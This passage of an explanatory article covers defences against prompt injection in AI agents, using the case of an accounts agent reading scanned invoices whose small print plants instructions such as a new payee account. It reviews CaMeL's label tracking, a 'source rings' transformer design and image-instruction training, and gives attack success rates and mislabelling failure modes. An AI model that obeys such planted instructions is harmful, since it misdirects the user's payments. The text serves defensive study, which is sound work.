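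Strict tracking stopped every attack, but the agent then completed fewer than half as many tasks. CaMeL's normal setting let 23.1% of attacks through because of a bug that Choi and colleagues reported to its developers. When the second model extracted a value from a tool's result, the software didn't copy the untrusted label to the value, so the conversion lost the value's source.

OCR output has the same weakness if the agent's model reads its labels as text. Suppose the OCR tool returns the invoice as JSON, with the table labelled "supplier" and the small print labelled "unknown". If someone has written the small print to look like another record labelled "firm", an accurate OCR engine will copy the fake record. A JSON parser would still read it as part of a single field of untrusted text, but the model might treat the printed label as real.

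Random codes would help here, because whoever printed the invoice couldn't know them. They can't protect a plain transcript or a Markdown page, which has no field names to attach them to. It is safer to keep the labels outside the model, where ordinary code can check them before a critical action.

### Source rings inside the transformer

*Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) gives the model source information separately from the text. The application assigns every token a ring number: 0 for the system message, 1 for the model's own output, 2 for the user's input and other permitted content, and 3 for untrusted outside content.

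The ring enters the transformer in two places. First, the model adds a learned list of numbers for the ring to the list that represents the token:

$$x_i = E_{\text{tok}}[t_i] + \alpha\, E_{\text{org}}[r_i].$$

Here $t_i$ is the token, $r_i$ is its ring, and $\alpha$ is a learned scale that keeps the ring signal from fading as the model processes it. Second, the ring changes the attention score $a_{ij}$, which sets how strongly token $i$ draws on token $j$:

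$$a_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} + B_{r_i, r_j}.$$

The first term is the usual score, computed from the content of the two tokens. $B$ is a table of 16 learned numbers, one for each pair of rings. Most start at zero, but those for Ring 1 or Ring 2 tokens attending to Ring 3 tokens start at a large negative value. A value of −5, for instance, would multiply a token's weight relative to the others by $e^{-5}$, or about 0.007. An attacker can't undo this by rewording the text, because the words don't determine the ring.

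The team added the rings to four existing open models and trained them in two stages. The first used 105,000 ordinary examples, including conversations, school mathematics and code, to adapt the models to the new signals. The second used 60,200 examples, of which 24,079 contained a planted instruction and a correct answer that did not follow it. Without the first stage, the defence worked just as well, but the models became much worse at ordinary requests.

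The next table covers one set of attacks that weren't used in training the models. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the ring model's answers to the original model's on ordinary requests, after adjusting for length. A score of 50% means no difference.

| Model | Attack success rate, original model | Same second-stage aim, no rings | With rings | Answers preferred, with rings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
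| SmolLM2-360M | 33.79% | 13.90% | 0.05% | 49.5% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 21.30% | 2.32% | 0.03% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.83% | 3.74% | 0.00% | 60.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.58% | 17.77% | 0.03% | 42.7% |

These are excellent results for small models. Two automated attacks with full access to the LLaMA model also succeeded less than 2% of the time. But both attacks were general-purpose, and Nasr and colleagues criticize evaluations that rely on such attacks without adapting them to the defence. The ring model hasn't been tested against the kind of search or human competition that broke spotlighting.

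The training labels were also better than a real application could provide. When the team planted an instruction in a document, they labelled the planted words Ring 3 and the rest of the document Ring 2. An accounts pipeline can't do that, because it has no record of which words somebody planted.

A realistic pipeline would put the whole invoice in Ring 3. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the model then suppresses legitimate content as strongly as an attack, so the agent might struggle to use the printed total. The test of ordinary requests wouldn't reveal this problem because it measured general instruction-following, not work on Ring 3 documents.

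### What happens when OCR text gets the wrong ring

The paper assumes that the application labels its input correctly. Applying its rules to the accounts agent gives these results:

| What the pipeline does with the invoice | Ring | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pastes the OCR text into the user message | 2 | The small print gets the same standing as the bookkeeper's request |
| Inserts the OCR text into the system message | 0 | The small print gets the operator's authority |
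| Has the agent's own model describe the page first | 1 | The description counts as the model's own words |
| Returns the OCR text as untrusted outside content | 3 | The model suppresses the small print, and the total with it |

The hurried developer's pipeline produces the first row. The rings have no effect in that case because the pipeline puts the converted text in Ring 2, where the user's real instructions belong. A cascaded voice agent has the same problem if it puts every transcript in Ring 2.

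A wrong label might even leave the firm worse off than having no rings. With the attention table switched off, attacks on the trained LLaMA model succeeded 68–90% of the time across four test sets, compared with 17–33% for the original model. The trained model seems to have relied on the table instead of resisting attacks on its own. A mislabelled invoice is slightly different because its tokens would also get the wrong ring signal at the input, but the table wouldn't suppress them either.

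Separate rings for separate parts of the page would be more useful. If the OCR tool labeled each region and the firm had good reason to trust the table of charges, the software could put the table in Ring 2 and the small print in Ring 3. The firm would also need access to the model's weights, which customers of a commercial API don't have.

### Training models on instructions in images

Ring numbers and role labels are easiest to assign when each message is text from one author. Sansoterra and colleagues studied user requests that are pictures. They started with 7,192 text examples, each pairing a system instruction with a user request. The two were compatible in half the examples and conflicted in the other half. For instance, a system message might require exactly three paragraphs while the user asked for something else.

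The team then made a copy of each example, drawing the user's request as black text in an image and leaving everything else unchanged. They trained two Qwen vision-language models to reason about the two instructions before answering. A simple program checked each answer and rewarded the model for following the user when the instructions were compatible and the system message when they conflicted. The team trained one version on text, one on images, and one on an equal mixture that never included the same example in both forms.

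None of the training examples involved harmful requests, but the training made the models better at refusing them. The table gives the attack success rate against the smaller model, which had the same safety prompt in every row. FigStep is Gong's set of harmful requests drawn as images.

| Training | FigStep | Harmful request split between image and text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.81% | 27.00% |
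| Text examples | 9.84% | 11.20% |
| Image examples | 8.45% | 7.40% |
| Mixture | 0.00% | 5.40% |

Text training carried over only partly to images, so developers can't assume that a model that ranks typed instructions well will do the same with pictures. The larger model was already safer and improved less. On requests in mirrored writing, it did worse with the mixture than with the safety prompt alone, at 15.34% compared with 10.62%. As a web agent, it carried out 18.0% of harmful tasks after training, down from 23.2%. Its score on a broad test of knowledge fell from 82.57% to 79.07%.

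### When a picture really is a request

People send real requests as pictures. The bookkeeper might photograph a handwritten list of bills and type only "do these". A model that ignored every instruction in a picture couldn't carry out that request, so developers have good reason to train models to follow such instructions.

The risk is that the model learns to follow instructions in any image, whoever wrote them. Sansoterra and colleagues prompted the model to treat instructions in images as the user's own. That works for the handwritten list, but on the scanned invoice it would give the small print the same authority as the bookkeeper. Their hierarchy has only two levels, system and user, and their attacks test harmful requests from the user. Their results don't show whether the trained models would resist a harmless-looking instruction from a stranger, such as one giving a new account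 number.

Some evidence suggests that the choice of training examples matters. In the Pictionary experiments, training models only on harmless instructions drawn as images made planted instructions in images more effective. Sansoterra and colleagues similarly trained the smaller model only on images that were compatible with the system message. The model learned to follow text in images but not when to refuse it, and harmful requests split between image and text succeeded 22.6% of the time, compared with 5.4% after training on the mixture, which included images that conflicted with the system message.

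Conflict examples would probably help with invoices too, but they would have to include a third party. In some, the picture would be the user's own note, which the model should follow. In others, it would be a supplier's document containing an instruction the user never approved. Knowing whether a picture came from the bookkeeper's camera or the firm's mailbox could help software label these cases, but it wouldn't always be enough, because the bookkeeper can also photograph a supplier's invoice.

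The typed request may be a better guide. In the test by Liu and colleagues, Gemini followed commands in page images when the user permitted it. GPT-5-nano followed nearly all the permitted commands as text but far fewer as images, so it might well ignore the handwritten list. A model that handled both cases well would take "do what my note says" as permission to follow the note, and "pay this invoice" as permission to use the amount and due date but not to change the payee.
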